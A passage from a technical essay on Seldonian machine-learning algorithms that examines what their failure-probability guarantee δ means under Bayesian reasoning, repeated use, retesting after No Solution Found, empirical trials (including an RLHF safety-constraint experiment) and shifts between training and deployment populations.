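where *B* measures the algorithm's degree of belief after it has seen the data *D*.

Their first objection is that the set of models satisfying this condition depends on the data and is therefore random, whereas the designer's goals are not. This objection seems weak, because the designer can fix the condition in advance and only the set of models that meet it varies. The set of models that would pass a safety test varies with the data in the same way.

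The second objection, which they consider more serious, is that it is dangerous to search through many models for one that looks safe. If *B* comes from applying a method such as Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, the failure probability can reach the min{1, δ|Θ|} given earlier.

A Bayesian can agree with this and reply that it doesn't apply to a true posterior probability. Let *q*(*D*) be the posterior probability that the chosen model is unsafe, given all the data. Once *D* is fixed, so is the choice of model, however many others the algorithm compared it with. If the algorithm returns a model only when *q*(*D*) ≤ δ, then averaging over all the datasets gives

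Pr(returned and unsafe) ≤ δ × Pr(returned).

So at most a fraction δ of the returned models are unsafe. This is better than the Seldonian guarantee, which doesn't limit that fraction. The algorithm needs no separate safety data and no correction for the number of models it compared, because a prior that correctly describes the models already accounts for lucky results. When good models are rare, such a prior makes an unusually good result less convincing.

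The Bayesian inequality is weaker because it averages over populations drawn from the prior as well as over datasets, while the Seldonian inequality holds for every population separately. Suppose that in one population every available classifier misses just over 10% of cases. A Bayesian algorithm with a uniform prior for each classifier's miss rate compares 20 classifiers on 1,000 records. It returns the best one if it has at most 84 misses, since the posterior probability that its miss rate exceeds 10% is then just under 5%. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the algorithm returns an unsafe classifier about 63% of the time.

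A Bayesian would say the prior was wrong. The uniform prior makes it extremely unlikely that 20 classifiers would all have nearly the same miss rate, just above the limit. With a prior that allowed for such populations, the algorithm would have been much more cautious. But the designer of a Seldonian algorithm doesn't know which populations users will apply it to, and has to give a guarantee that holds even if everyone's prior is wrong. I think Thomas and colleagues made the right choice for that purpose.

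The hospital can use both approaches. The Seldonian guarantee allows any method of choosing the candidate, so the algorithm can use a prior and a posterior in its search and still run a safety test on the candidate it selects. After the test, the hospital can calculate a posterior probability for its classifier and report it alongside δ and the prior it used. A bad prior would make the posterior probability misleading, but the failure rate would still be at most δ.

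### Error rates that depend on the strength of the evidence

Some statisticians have looked for an error rate that is valid over repeated use and also reflects the data in hand. In 1977, Jack Kiefer proposed sorting the possible results into groups and reporting the error rate within the group that contains the actual result. In 2003, James Berger argued for a particular way to form the groups, which he hoped would satisfy the followers of Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman.

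The simplest case has two exact hypotheses, for example that the classifier misses 11% of cases or that it misses 8%. Berger's method puts each result that favours one hypothesis in a group with a result that favours the other equally strongly, as measured by *p*-values. Let *R* be the probability of the observed data under the 11% hypothesis divided by their probability under the 8% hypothesis. If the test rejects the 11% hypothesis, the error rate within the group is

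*R* / (1 + *R*).

This is also the posterior probability of the 11% hypothesis if the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, so a frequentist and a Bayesian can report the same number. The numbers match exactly for continuous measurements and approximately for counts.

With 85 misses, *R* is about 1/26 and the error rate is about 3.7%. With 20 misses, the error rate is less than one in 100 billion. The ordinary error rate for a classifier with an 11% miss rate is about 0.5% in both cases, because such a classifier gets 85 misses or fewer about 0.5% of the time. That figure is too low for the first hospital, because its 85 misses are the weakest result that passes.

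This compromise is harder to apply to the hospital's question. "Unsafe" and "safe" each cover a range of miss rates, above and below 10%, so the hospital would have to decide how much weight to give each rate. Those weights act much like a prior. The formula also treats the two hypotheses as equally likely, so a hospital that expects 90% of its candidates to miss 11% of cases should still use the 26% from the earlier calculation rather than the 3.7%.

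The statistician must also fix the groups before the data arrive. Lawrence Brown wrote in his *Comment* on conditional confidence that a frequentist procedure must be "anticipatory". The statistician must work out in advance what every possible result would lead to, not just find an error rate that looks right for the result in hand. A hospital that wants to report a conditional error rate would therefore have to write down, before the safety test, what it will report after 85 misses and after 20.

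## Counting failures over many runs, users and retests

The repetition in the definition of δ is largely hypothetical, because outside simulations nobody collects a thousand new sets of patient records and trains a classifier on each. In practice, different people use the same algorithm on different problems. One hospital screens for a disease, another predicts which patients will return within a month, and a university predicts grades, each with its own population, rule and δ.

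### The long run over different problems

Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, argue that this second kind of repetition is what matters. Textbooks describe drawing data repeatedly from one fixed problem, but in practice people use a statistical procedure on a series of different problems. They credit the point to Neyman. Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, illustrates it with a computer program that many people use to calculate confidence intervals, each choosing their own confidence level. If the program reported 90% confidence on average but only 70% of its intervals contained the true value, it would be misleading, however different the users' problems were.

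The same count works for Seldonian algorithms. Suppose *N* users each run an algorithm once, and user *i* chooses δ*ᵢ*. Each run has a probability of at most δ*ᵢ* of returning an unsafe model, and expected values add up whether or not the runs are independent, so

expected number of failures ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ*ₙ*, with *n* = *N*.

If 40 users choose δ = 0.05, 50 choose 0.01 and 10 choose 0.1, the expected number of failures in their 100 runs is at most 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. If the runs are also independent, then by the law of large numbers the share of failures among many users is very unlikely to be much above the average δ. Berger uses the same law to prove the corresponding result for confidence intervals.

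This average is a weaker guarantee than the Seldonian inequality. *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments* points out that a guarantee over repeated use doesn't require a procedure to be accurate on repeated measurements of the same quantity. For example, an algorithm could fail on 20% of datasets from one population and never fail on datasets from three others, for an average failure rate of 5%. The Seldonian inequality rules this out because it applies to each population separately.

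Averaging over problems is more useful for judging a quasi-Seldonian algorithm. Bayarri and Berger examine a 95% confidence interval for a success rate, computed from 50 observations. Its coverage depends on the true rate and can be as low as 88.4%. A "textbook frequentist" would therefore call it an 88.4% interval, while a "practical frequentist" would average its coverage over the true rates that might come up in real problems and get close to 95%.

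The hospital's *t* test has a similar weakness, because unsafe classifiers just above the 10% limit, and only those, pass more often than δ allows. Among many users whose unsafe candidates exceed the limit by different amounts, the average pass rate could easily be below 5%. That would reassure a vendor responsible for all of those users, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose own search keeps producing candidates just above the limit.

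*Repeated sampling from the same population?*, a critique of Neyman and his co-author Egon Pearson, argues that scientists don't know enough about their tests and populations to be sure that imagined replications would be equivalent to the original. This is a problem for Pearson's version, which relies on imagined repetitions of one test, but the sum of the δs doesn't require the runs to be equivalent. However, the sum describes a group of users, while a hospital cares mostly about its own run.

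### Training again every month

A single user can also run the algorithm many times. Suppose the hospital retrains its classifier every month on independent data at δ = 0.05. The expected number of failures in a year is at most 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, and the chance of at least one is at most 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. If the monthly datasets overlap, the expected number is still at most 0.6, but the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 60%.

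These figures are upper bounds. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of a failure during the year is about 6%. But some users retrain much more often. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2015 that companies commonly retrain their ad-selection policies every day. With daily retraining, δ = 0.05 allows up to about 18 expected failures a year.

The hospital can limit the chance of any failure during the year to 5% by running each month's test at 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. The exact cut-off then falls from 84 misses to 75. A classifier that misses 8% of cases would pass about 30% of the time instead of 70%, so the hospital would see many more NSFs.

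When training is repeated each month, the fallback after NSF is the classifier already in use, which may be unsafe. If one run in five returns a model, an unsafe classifier stays in use for five months on average. Over many years, the share of months with an unsafe classifier in use approaches the share of returned models that are unsafe, which was 29% in the earlier example where 80% of candidates were unsafe.

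### Copied models and shared datasets

Suppose a company trains one model at δ = 0.05 and copies it to a million devices. This is one run, so the model has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe, and if it is unsafe, all million devices have the problem. If each device instead trained its own model on independent data, with a true failure rate of 5%, about 50,000 devices would have unsafe models, give or take a few hundred. At that failure rate, the expected number of unsafe devices is the same in both cases, but the company would need to plan for them very differently.

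Users who train on the same public dataset can also fail together. If 100 hospitals run identical software on identical data with the same random seed, they all get the same classifier. If the true failure rate is 5%, there is a 5% chance that all 100 fail; otherwise none does. If each hospital had its own independent dataset, at least one would almost certainly fail, but the chance of ten or more failures would be only about 3%.

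Hospitals that share only their safety data can still fail together. If the public records used for the safety test happen to contain unusually many easy cases, unsafe classifiers from many hospitals may pass, even if each hospital trained on its own patients. To work out how many hospitals could fail at once, a regulator needs to know which datasets they share as well as their δs.

### Several rules for one model

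Thomas and colleagues give each rule its own δ. In the earlier example, the hospital used 0.05 for missed cases and 0.01 for false alarms. The chance that a run returns a classifier that breaks at least one rule is at most the sum of the two, 6%. An algorithm could reach this limit by returning classifiers that break the missed-case rule on 5% of datasets and the false-alarm rule on a different 1%.

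The usual safety test does better than this. Once the training data are fixed, they determine the candidate and which rules it breaks. If it breaks the rule on missed cases, it must pass that rule's test to be returned, which happens at most 5% of the time. If it breaks only the false-alarm rule, it passes that rule's test at most 1% of the time. Every unsafe candidate is covered by one of these limits, so the chance of returning a classifier that breaks either rule is at most 5%, the larger of the two δs.

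The hospital can therefore write one joint constraint with δ = 0.05, test each rule at the full 0.05, and return the classifier only if it passes both tests. The same reasoning applies to a limit on the gap between two groups' errors. Thomas and colleagues test each direction at δ/2, but a candidate's gap can't be too large in both directions, so testing each at δ would be enough. Testing at the full δ is enough only when the algorithm tests a single candidate and requires it to pass every test.

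### Trying again after No Solution Found

A hospital that gets NSF will want to adjust its search and try again. Suppose it tests ten candidates on the same 1,000 safety records, stops at the first one that passes, and all ten are unsafe. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing, so by the union bound, the chance of returning an unsafe classifier can be as high as 50%. If the tests were independent, it would be up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. If the classifiers miss almost the same patients, it could be close to 5%.

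The 50% limit assumes that the hospital learns only that a candidate failed its test. The hospital could then have listed its candidates in advance, in the order it would try them. But suppose it also sees how many cases the first candidate missed and uses that number to choose the second. A failing candidate can miss from 85 to 1,000 cases, which allows up to 916 different second candidates. The union bound has to cover them all, and 916 × 0.05 is far above 1, so it no longer sets any limit.

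The actual failure probability may be much lower, but it now depends on how people at the hospital respond to each result, which is hard to put into a formula. If they see which patients the classifier missed, they can correct exactly those errors, and the next candidate will then pass without being any better for other patients.

UMass' *Advanced Topics* tutorial page therefore requires a run that follows NSF to use entirely new safety data. The 2015 paper was less strict: its algorithm Daedalus, which searches for better policies as new data arrive, discards its test data after accepting a new policy but keeps them after NSF. Thomas and colleagues justify keeping the data by applying δ to each iteration separately, which means the probability of failure over the whole series can grow.

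They also propose a variant that never discards its test data. They acknowledge that old test data then influence which policies the algorithm tests later, but they prefer the variant because its growing test set tightens the bounds. In their experiments at δ = 0.05, the error rate was zero on two problems and below 0.6% on the third. These rates are encouraging, but they may be due more to the candidates than to how the variant reuses data. If the search rarely proposes unsafe policies, the test has few chances to pass one.

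Using fresh safety data for each test solves the problem of learning from earlier tests, but each attempt still adds to the risk. If ten unsafe candidates are each tested on their own 1,000 records, the chance of at least one failure can reach 40%. The hospital would also need 10,000 records of people with the disease.

The hospital can limit its total chance of failure by dividing δ among its attempts. If it plans ten attempts and tests each candidate at 0.005, the chance of any failure over all ten is at most 5%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the same margin takes 1,769 safety records instead of 1,000, still far fewer than 10,000. But the hospital has to fix the number of attempts in advance, and if it reuses the same records, it must see nothing from each test except whether the candidate passed.

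The hospital can avoid dividing δ among candidates by testing them in a fixed order, from most to least cautious. But it must stop at the first failure, so it can't use this method to test another candidate after a run has ended in NSF.

Berger is wary of this method, which drug companies use to claim several effects for one drug. He doubts that anyone who ran 101 tests at the 5% level and saw the first 100 succeed would bet on all 100 results being correct. He also calculates that if half the null hypotheses are true, at least about 2α of the series with any success contain a false success. This calculation treats the hypotheses as unrelated, like pain relief and weight loss. His objection is weaker for the hospital, because if one threshold is safe then every more cautious one is too, and the hospital deploys only the last threshold that passes.

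The hospital could also collect more safety records and retest the same candidate. Suppose it tests a classifier just above the 10% limit on 1,000 records and, if the classifier fails, adds 1,000 more and retests it on all 2,000. The retest raises the classifier's chance of passing at least once from 4.9% to about 8%. If the hospital keeps adding records and retesting, a classifier close enough to the limit will almost certainly pass eventually.

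A test that is valid at any stopping time prevents this. One simple version assigns half of δ to the first test, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds 0.05, whenever the hospital stops. The first test becomes only slightly harder, with a cut-off of 81 misses instead of 84, but the tenth uses a level of about 0.00005. As a more refined way to reuse data, UMass suggests confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once. It also mentions the reusable holdout, which limits how much each answer reveals about the held-back data. It lists adapting either method to Seldonian algorithms as an open problem.

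### Choosing among thousands of policies

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to choose a policy and test it on the same data. It adds random noise to the selection, so that changing one record changes the probability of any particular selection by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε is small. Because no single record has much influence, the selection can't closely fit chance patterns in the sample.

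The method first goes through the list of policies, compares a noisy version of each one's lower confidence bound with a noisy threshold, and keeps those that pass, up to a maximum number. It then calculates new bounds without noise for those policies, at a stricter error level that corrects for the selection. If any policies satisfy all the rules, it returns the one with the best estimated result. Otherwise it keeps the existing policy, which has the same role as NSF.

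Cho and colleagues tested the method on data from a large technology company that was deciding which users should receive text messages. A new policy had to increase user retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. A single error level, α = 0.1, limited the chance of returning a policy that failed either requirement. There were 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations.

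With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level equally, each policy would have had only 0.1/2,949 ≈ 0.00003. In the experiment, SNPL kept at most ten policies. With the paper's settings, its correction reduces the overall error level from 0.1 to about 0.08, which leaves about 0.008 for each of the ten. (Both methods also have to allow for the two rules.)

Cho and colleagues report that SNPL returned a new policy up to 300% more often than the alternatives, which included splitting the data, and that the new policy's improvement was up to 150% larger. These are the best results, from a problem where the differences between policies were small compared with the noise. SNPL still needed some separate data. The researchers had used most of the company's roughly 1.2 million observations to construct the 2,949 policies, and couldn't use those observations again for the safety guarantee.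 "The entire dataset" in the paper's description of the method therefore means the remaining 13,000.

### The price of a smaller δ

Most of these remedies use a smaller δ for each test, which requires more data. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of records needed for a given margin is proportional to ln(1/δ). Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies that number by ln(1,000)/ln(20) ≈ 2.3, so the hospital would need about 2,300 safety records to keep the margin it had with 1,000. Each further tenfold reduction in δ would add about 770 records.

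The next table gives the number of safety records needed to pass a classifier that misses exactly 8% of them.

| δ | Records needed: Hoeffding | Records needed: Student's *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,750 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 5,760 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 8,630 | 1,760 |
| 0.000001 | 17,270 | 4,170 |

The *t* test needs fewer records than an exact test at every level, but its approximation becomes less reliable as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.05, it passes a classifier just above the 10% limit about 1.2 times as often as δ allows. At δ = 0.001, with 1,000 records, it accepts up to 74 misses, so a classifier just above the limit passes about 0.27% of the time, 2.7 times as often as δ allows. A user who needs a very small δ, or who divides δ among many tests, therefore has more reason to use an exact test.

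If the hospital can't collect more records, it has to accept a stricter cut-off. With 1,000 records, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 lowers the Hoeffding cut-off from 61 misses to 41 and the exact test's cut-off from 84 to 71. A classifier that misses 8% of cases would then pass the exact test about 16% of the time instead of 70%.

δ should be smaller when a failure would cause more harm, but the failure count doesn't measure harm. A classifier that misses 10.1% of cases and one that misses half of them each count as one failure. Summing the δs over many users also gives a badly targeted text message the same weight as a dangerous insulin dose.

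If *Lᵢ* is the largest loss that a failure could cause for user *i*, the expected loss from failures is at most the sum of *δᵢLᵢ* over all users. A user whose failures could cause 100 times as much loss would need a δ 100 times smaller to keep the same limit on expected loss. Under Hoeffding's inequality, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 takes about 2.5 times as much safety data for the same margin.

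## Checking the failure rate by training again and again

Researchers can estimate an algorithm's failure rate by treating a large dataset or a simulator as the population and running the algorithm on many training datasets sampled from it. Papers that propose a Seldonian algorithm often report such an experiment along with the proof.

### The procedure

Suppose researchers want to test the hospital's algorithm and have a pool of old records that includes 50,000 people with the disease. They treat the pool as the whole population and repeat three steps:

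1. Draw a dataset from the pool at random.
2. Run the whole algorithm on it, including the split, the search and the safety test.
3. If the algorithm returns a classifier, measure its miss rate on a large number of records, and count a failure if the rate is above 10%.

The measured failure rate is the number of failures divided by the total number of trials, including those that end in NSF. Researchers usually measure it at several dataset sizes and plot it against size, with a horizontal line at δ. If the guarantee holds, the curve should stay at or below the line, apart from random variation.

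A second plot beside this one should show how often the algorithm returned a model, because an algorithm that always returns NSF also has a failure rate of zero.

The third step is easy to get wrong because the researchers only estimate each model's miss rate. Weber and colleagues evaluated the classifiers from their algorithm ELF on a much larger dataset that ELF had not used. In the loan experiments with RobinHood, the contextual-bandit algorithm of 2019, each trial used 40% of the data for training and 60% for evaluation. The largest training sets had 400 records, which left about 600 for evaluation.

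With 600 records, a miss rate near 10% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If every classifier the hospital's algorithm returned had a true miss rate of 9%, the true failure rate would be zero. But about 18% of the classifiers would miss more than 60 of the 600 cases, so the researchers would report a failure rate of up to 18%. Conversely, a classifier with a true miss rate of 11% would look safe about 24% of the time.

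### Grades, insulin, loans and jobs

Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 university students in Brazil. A classifier predicted from nine entrance exams whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0. They tried five fairness rules, each limiting a difference between men and women, for example in how often the classifier wrongly predicts a low average. They set δ = 0.05 and ran 250 trials.

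Only their Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably obeyed all five rules. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, always returned a classifier, and each produced unfair ones under at least one rule. These failures show that unfair classifiers were easy to produce from these data and that the researchers' check could detect them.

The diabetes experiment used a detailed simulator of human metabolism. A policy determined how much insulin a person should inject before a meal, and the training data were simulated days under an existing policy. A new policy was unsafe if it made low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned an unsafe policy, and it could improve on the existing policy with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the safety constraint often returned unsafe policies, even though its objective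 penalised low blood sugar. The supplement describes the reinforcement learning algorithm as quasi-Seldonian, so the 200 trials also tested the approximation it relies on.

The RobinHood experiments were smaller. In one comparison on loan applications, the designers averaged the results over 50 trials and reported a failure rate within the acceptable 5%.

For the 500 ELF trials, none of which produced an unfair classifier, Weber and colleagues made up part of the population. They resampled the employment labels so that they depended on race as well as on the other features, and calculated each person's later outcome as

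α × prediction + (1 − α) × random noise,

with α = 0.9 in the main experiment. (This α is unrelated to the limit on average harm.) The existing fairness methods always broke the rule for Black youth and often broke the one for White youth too. One of those methods was itself quasi-Seldonian. Its guarantee covered ordinary fairness rules, such as equal error rates, and gave no protection against a later effect that its user hadn't put into *g*.

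A more recent example is SNPL, which chooses and tests a policy on the same data. Cho and colleagues report that it kept the desired error level for safety in their experiments on company data. One version has a guarantee for finite samples, and another has a guarantee that holds only as the sample grows. For the second version, repeated trials are the main way to check whether a realistic sample is large enough.

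### Thirty trials with a language model

Chittepu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models in 2025. Their method, HC-RLHF, starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt and labeling which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The method uses the helpfulness labels to train a reward model, which scores how helpful a response is, and the harmfulness labels to train a cost model, which scores how harmful it is.

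HC-RLHF then fine-tunes a language model to earn as much reward as possible without drifting too far from the original model. During fine-tuning, the average cost plus an inflated margin has to stay below a limit τ. The resulting candidate answers held-out prompts (4,000 in the main set-up), and the cost model scores the answers. The safety test applies the Student's *t* bound to these scores. If it returns NSF, the developers can keep the original model.

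The constraint function is therefore

*g*(θ) = (average cost of the model's responses) − τ.

To measure the failure rate, the researchers set τ = 0 and δ = 0.1 and used the smallest of their three models, Qwen2-1.5B, because repeated training takes a lot of compute. They trained it 30 times on samples of 1,000 prompts and judged each result on a large held-out dataset. There were no failures, and every candidate passed the safety test.

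Every candidate passed the safety test and every returned model was safe, so all 30 candidates were safe. A program whose safety test approved everything would have given the same 30 results. The experiment is good evidence that the search finds safe models in this setting, but not evidence of how often the test would catch an unsafe one.

It also takes the cost model for granted. In this application, the dataset *D* consists of prompts, so the human labels behind the cost model are not part of what varies in the guarantee. The same cost model defines *g*, runs the safety test and judges the finished models. If it gave low scores to some harmful kind of answer, the measured failure rate would still be zero. (And because *g* is an average, a safe model can still give some harmful answers.)

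In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a larger model once at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF returned a safe model each time, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, produced unsafe models at the two strictest limits. The researchers warn that one trial can't establish that Safe RLHF meets the guarantee at any of these limits. The same is true of HC-RLHF, because an algorithm that fails half the time still has an even chance of succeeding in a single trial.

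A single failure is more informative. If an algorithm's failure rate is at most 10%, the first trial will fail with probability at most 10%, so a failure there is already a reason for suspicion.

### How precise the count is

If the true failure rate is *p* and the researchers run *N* independent trials, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

For *p* = 0.05 and *N* = 250, the standard error of the measured failure rate is 1.4 percentage points. An algorithm that fails exactly 5% of the time will therefore usually have a measured rate between about 2.3% and 7.7%.

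This formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because a measured rate of zero makes the standard error zero. Chittepu and colleagues report a failure rate of 0 "with a standard deviation of 0", which could give the impression that 30 trials left no uncertainty about the rate.

A binomial upper limit avoids the problem. For *K* failures in *N* trials, the 95% upper limit is the largest failure rate at which *K* or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least 5%. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026), a paper on controllers that learn about a system while operating it, uses the same formula to decide whether a policy fails rarely enough in simulation. With no failures, the limit is

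1 − 0.05^(1/*N*),

which is roughly 3/*N* when *N* is large.

| Trials | Experiment of this size | Standard error if the true rate is 5% | 95% upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HC-RLHF at each of five limits | 21.8 points | 95% |
| 30 | HC-RLHF, repeated training | 4.0 points | 9.5% |
| 50 | RobinHood, loans | 3.1 points | 5.8% |
| 200 | Diabetes simulator | 1.5 points | 1.5% |
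| 250 | Student grades | 1.4 points | 1.2% |
| 500 | ELF | 1.0 points | 0.6% |

The 30 HC-RLHF trials put the upper limit at 9.5%, barely under the paper's δ of 10%. A single failure would have raised it to 14.9%. Even with no failures, bringing the limit down to δ takes at least 29 trials at δ = 0.1, 59 at δ = 0.05, 299 at δ = 0.01 and 2,995 at δ = 0.001. For a large language model and a small δ, nobody is likely to pay for that much training.

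A trial that ends in NSF produces no classifier, so it doesn't help estimate how often the classifiers that users would deploy are unfair. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a classifier in 91% of trials, or about 455 out of 500. None was unfair, so the upper limit on the unfair share of returned classifiers is about 0.7%. If ELF had returned only 50 classifiers, again with none unfair, that limit would have been 5.8%, while the limit on the failure rate across all 500 trials would still have been 0.6%.

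### The pool becomes the population

When researchers resample one dataset, the failure rate they measure applies to that dataset. More trials reduce the noise in the count, but they add no new students or patients. For example, if the hospital's pool contains unusually few early-stage cases, the samples will tend to have too few as well, and even 100,000 trials would not reveal the shortage.

Small pools can also distort the count. Suppose the pool has only 2,000 people with the disease and the researchers draw 1,000 of them without replacement for the safety test. A sample containing half the pool usually matches the pool more closely than a fresh sample matches a large population. A classifier that misses just over 10% of the pool would therefore pass the exact binomial test about 1% of the time, compared with 4.9% on fresh samples, so the test would look about five times as strict as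 it is.

Drawing with replacement, as in the bootstrap, solves that problem but can put the same case in both the training data and the safety data. Suppose the researchers draw 1,000 training cases and 1,000 safety cases this way from a pool of 10,000. About 9.5% of the safety cases will also be in the training data. A classifier that has memorised its training cases and misses 10.5% of all others will then miss only about 9.5% of the safety cases on average, and it will pass the exact test about 13% of the time instead of less than 2%.

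Whether that counts against the algorithm depends on which records the researchers use to judge the classifier. The classifier misses about 9.5% of cases in the whole pool, so it is safe for the population from which they drew the data. It misses 10.5% on separate held-out records, so they would count it as a failure there. To test the inequality, they should judge each model on the population that supplied its training set. Chittepu and colleagues combined bootstrap samples with a held-out dataset, but the overlap would be tiny if they drew the 1,000 prompts from a pool as large as the 72,000 they used for training elsewhere in the paper.

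A simulator can supply as many new datasets as the researchers want, so it has none of these problems. But it still represents only one distribution, while the theorem covers every distribution that meets its assumptions. This matters for approximate tests such as the *t* test, which is only slightly too lenient for the hospital's classifier but far too lenient for the tumour network. Researchers who tried it only on the hospital's records would see almost nothing wrong.

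They can reduce this risk by trying several populations. Weber and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, creating eleven versions of the foster-care data, and ELF returned no unfair classifier in any of them. But these versions differ only in how strongly predictions affect later outcomes, so testing on them would not reveal a weakness that appears only when, for example, the unwanted event is rare.

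Experiments test the actual program, whereas the theorem's proof covers only the algorithm on paper. If a programmer accidentally let the search use the safety records, the proof would no longer apply to the program, but repeated trials might expose the mistake.

### When the measured rate is far below δ

A measured failure rate of 0.4% at δ = 0.05 is consistent with the guarantee. The rate may be this low because the upper bound is very conservative, the algorithm returned few models, or the search proposed few unsafe candidates. A user whose data produce worse candidates could have a much higher failure rate with the same program.

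Researchers can separate these causes because they can judge every candidate, including those that the safety test rejects. Suppose δ = 0.05 and 250 trials produce 3 failures, a rate of 1.2%. If 100 of the candidates were unsafe, the test passed 3% of them, which is within the 5% limit. If only 10 were unsafe, the test passed 30% of them. A valid test would pass 3 or more out of 10 only about 1% of the time, so the test in the second case is probably faulty. The usual plot would show 1.2% in both cases, below the line at δ.

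It therefore helps to make unsafe candidates common. One RobinHood experiment did this with data from people who had learned an invented mathematical operator from one of three tutorials. One tutorial gave men the correct definition and women a wrong one. The designers also reweighted the data to represent a group that was 80% male, so a policy could raise the average score while treating women unfairly.

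The researchers can also check the safety test separately, without retraining. They take a classifier that misses just over 10% of the pool, draw 10,000 sets of 1,000 safety records with replacement, and count how often it passes. The exact test should pass it about 490 times and the *t* test about 610 times. The standard error of each pass rate is about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference of 1.2 points would be obvious.

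The same check would work for HC-RLHF. The researchers could score one finished model's answers to a large set of prompts and set τ slightly below the average score, which makes the model unsafe by definition. They could then draw thousands of safety sets from the scores and see whether the model passes more than 10% of the time. This wouldn't detect safety records leaking into the search, so it can't replace trials of the whole algorithm. But it would test the part that the 30 trials didn't.

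### When the measured rate is slightly above δ

Suppose 250 trials at δ = 0.05 produce 16 failures, a measured rate of 6.4%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, 16 or more failures would occur about 19% of the time, so this result is weak evidence against the guarantee. The probability of seeing at least that many failures first drops below 5% at 19 failures, a measured rate of 7.6%.

The plots show 50 measured rates, one for each combination of five rules and ten dataset sizes. If every true rate were 5%, we would expect two or three of the 50 measured rates to reach 7.6% by chance. A single high point is therefore less worrying than a curve that stays above the line at several neighbouring sizes, provided the researchers ran separate trials for each size.

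A small excess over δ is hard to detect this way. The hospital's *t* test could give a failure rate of up to about 6.1%. With 250 trials, an algorithm with that true rate would reach 19 failures only about one time in five. The researchers would need about 2,600 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the excess. So if a quasi-Seldonian algorithm's failure rate stays near or below δ in 250 trials, its approximation can't be far off for that population, but it may still be slightly too lenient.

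If a high rate persists over many new trials and the test is a *t* test, the likely cause is its approximation, and the researchers can switch to an exact or Hoeffding bound and run the trials again. If the bound is already valid for every distribution, that cause is ruled out, and they should check whether the training and judging data came from the same population, whether the judging set was large enough, and whether the search used any safety records. If all of that is in order, the program has a bug or the proof has a mistake, even if the results on other populations are good.

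## Whether the fresh samples resemble the world of deployment

The "fresh datasets" in the definition of δ come from the same source as the training data, and *g* is usually an average over that source too. Researchers who run repeated trials also judge the finished models on that population. A hospital, however, uses its classifier on people who fall ill later. If those patients differ from the original source, the inequality still holds for that source but does not apply to them.

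Before applying δ to its own patients, the hospital has to check that:

- the records are independent of each other;
- they represent the people the classifier will affect;
- the source stays the same after training;
- nobody has tampered with the records, and they contain no serious errors;
- *g* measures the harm that the hospital wants to avoid.

### Independent records

The safety test treats its 1,000 records as independent. Suppose they are four scans from each of 250 patients, and the classifier either catches all four of a patient's scans or misses all four. The exact test allows 84 misses, so the classifier passes if it misses at most 21 patients. A classifier with a miss rate just above 10% passes about 23% of the time, more than four times as often as δ = 0.05 allows.

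Hoeffding's inequality also requires independence, although its wide margin can hide a violation. It allows up to 61 misses, and the same classifier passes about 2% of the time. But if the 1,000 records are 20 scans from each of 50 patients, the classifier passes about 25% of the time.

The hospital can fix this by keeping one scan per patient or by treating each patient's average as a single measurement. In the first case, it has 250 measurements, not 1,000. It should also keep all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split, or the classifier may do well on the safety data just because it has seen those patients before.

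### People missing from the records

The hospital's safety records come from people whose disease doctors confirmed. They don't include people with undiagnosed disease, who are probably also harder for a classifier to detect.

Suppose one case in five goes undiagnosed, and the classifier misses 7% of the diagnosed cases and 25% of the undiagnosed ones. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 25% = 10.6%, so it is unsafe. But the safety records contain only diagnosed cases, so it passes the exact test about 96% of the time. More records of the same kind would push the pass rate closer to 100%, because they reduce the sampling error but not the bias.

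### A change in the mix of patients

Even a representative sample can go out of date. Suppose 20% of the people with the disease belong to a group in which the classifier misses 20% of cases, and it misses 5% of cases among everyone else. The overall miss rate is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%,

so the classifier is safe. If the group's share then rises to 50%, the miss rate becomes

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%.

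The classifier hasn't changed, but it is now unsafe. It crosses the 10% limit when the group's share reaches one third.

If the hospital's search produces a classifier like this on every run, about 70% of runs return it, since that is how often a classifier with an 8% miss rate passes the exact test. The failure rate is then zero on the old population but about 70% on the new one. With 4,000 safety records from the old population, the failure rate on the new one would be over 99%. δ does not limit this kind of failure, because a single change in the population affects every run.

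Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, write *g*′ for the same rule measured on the population the model is used on after deployment. They point out that Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ does not imply Pr(*g*′(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such changes can happen within a few years. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) applies income classifiers trained on 2014 data from individual US states to data from 2018. The change in the population could make the classifiers less accurate and less fair. The paper also derives bounds on how much less fair a classifier can become, if the user can bound the size of the shift.

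### Guarantees for a known or bounded shift

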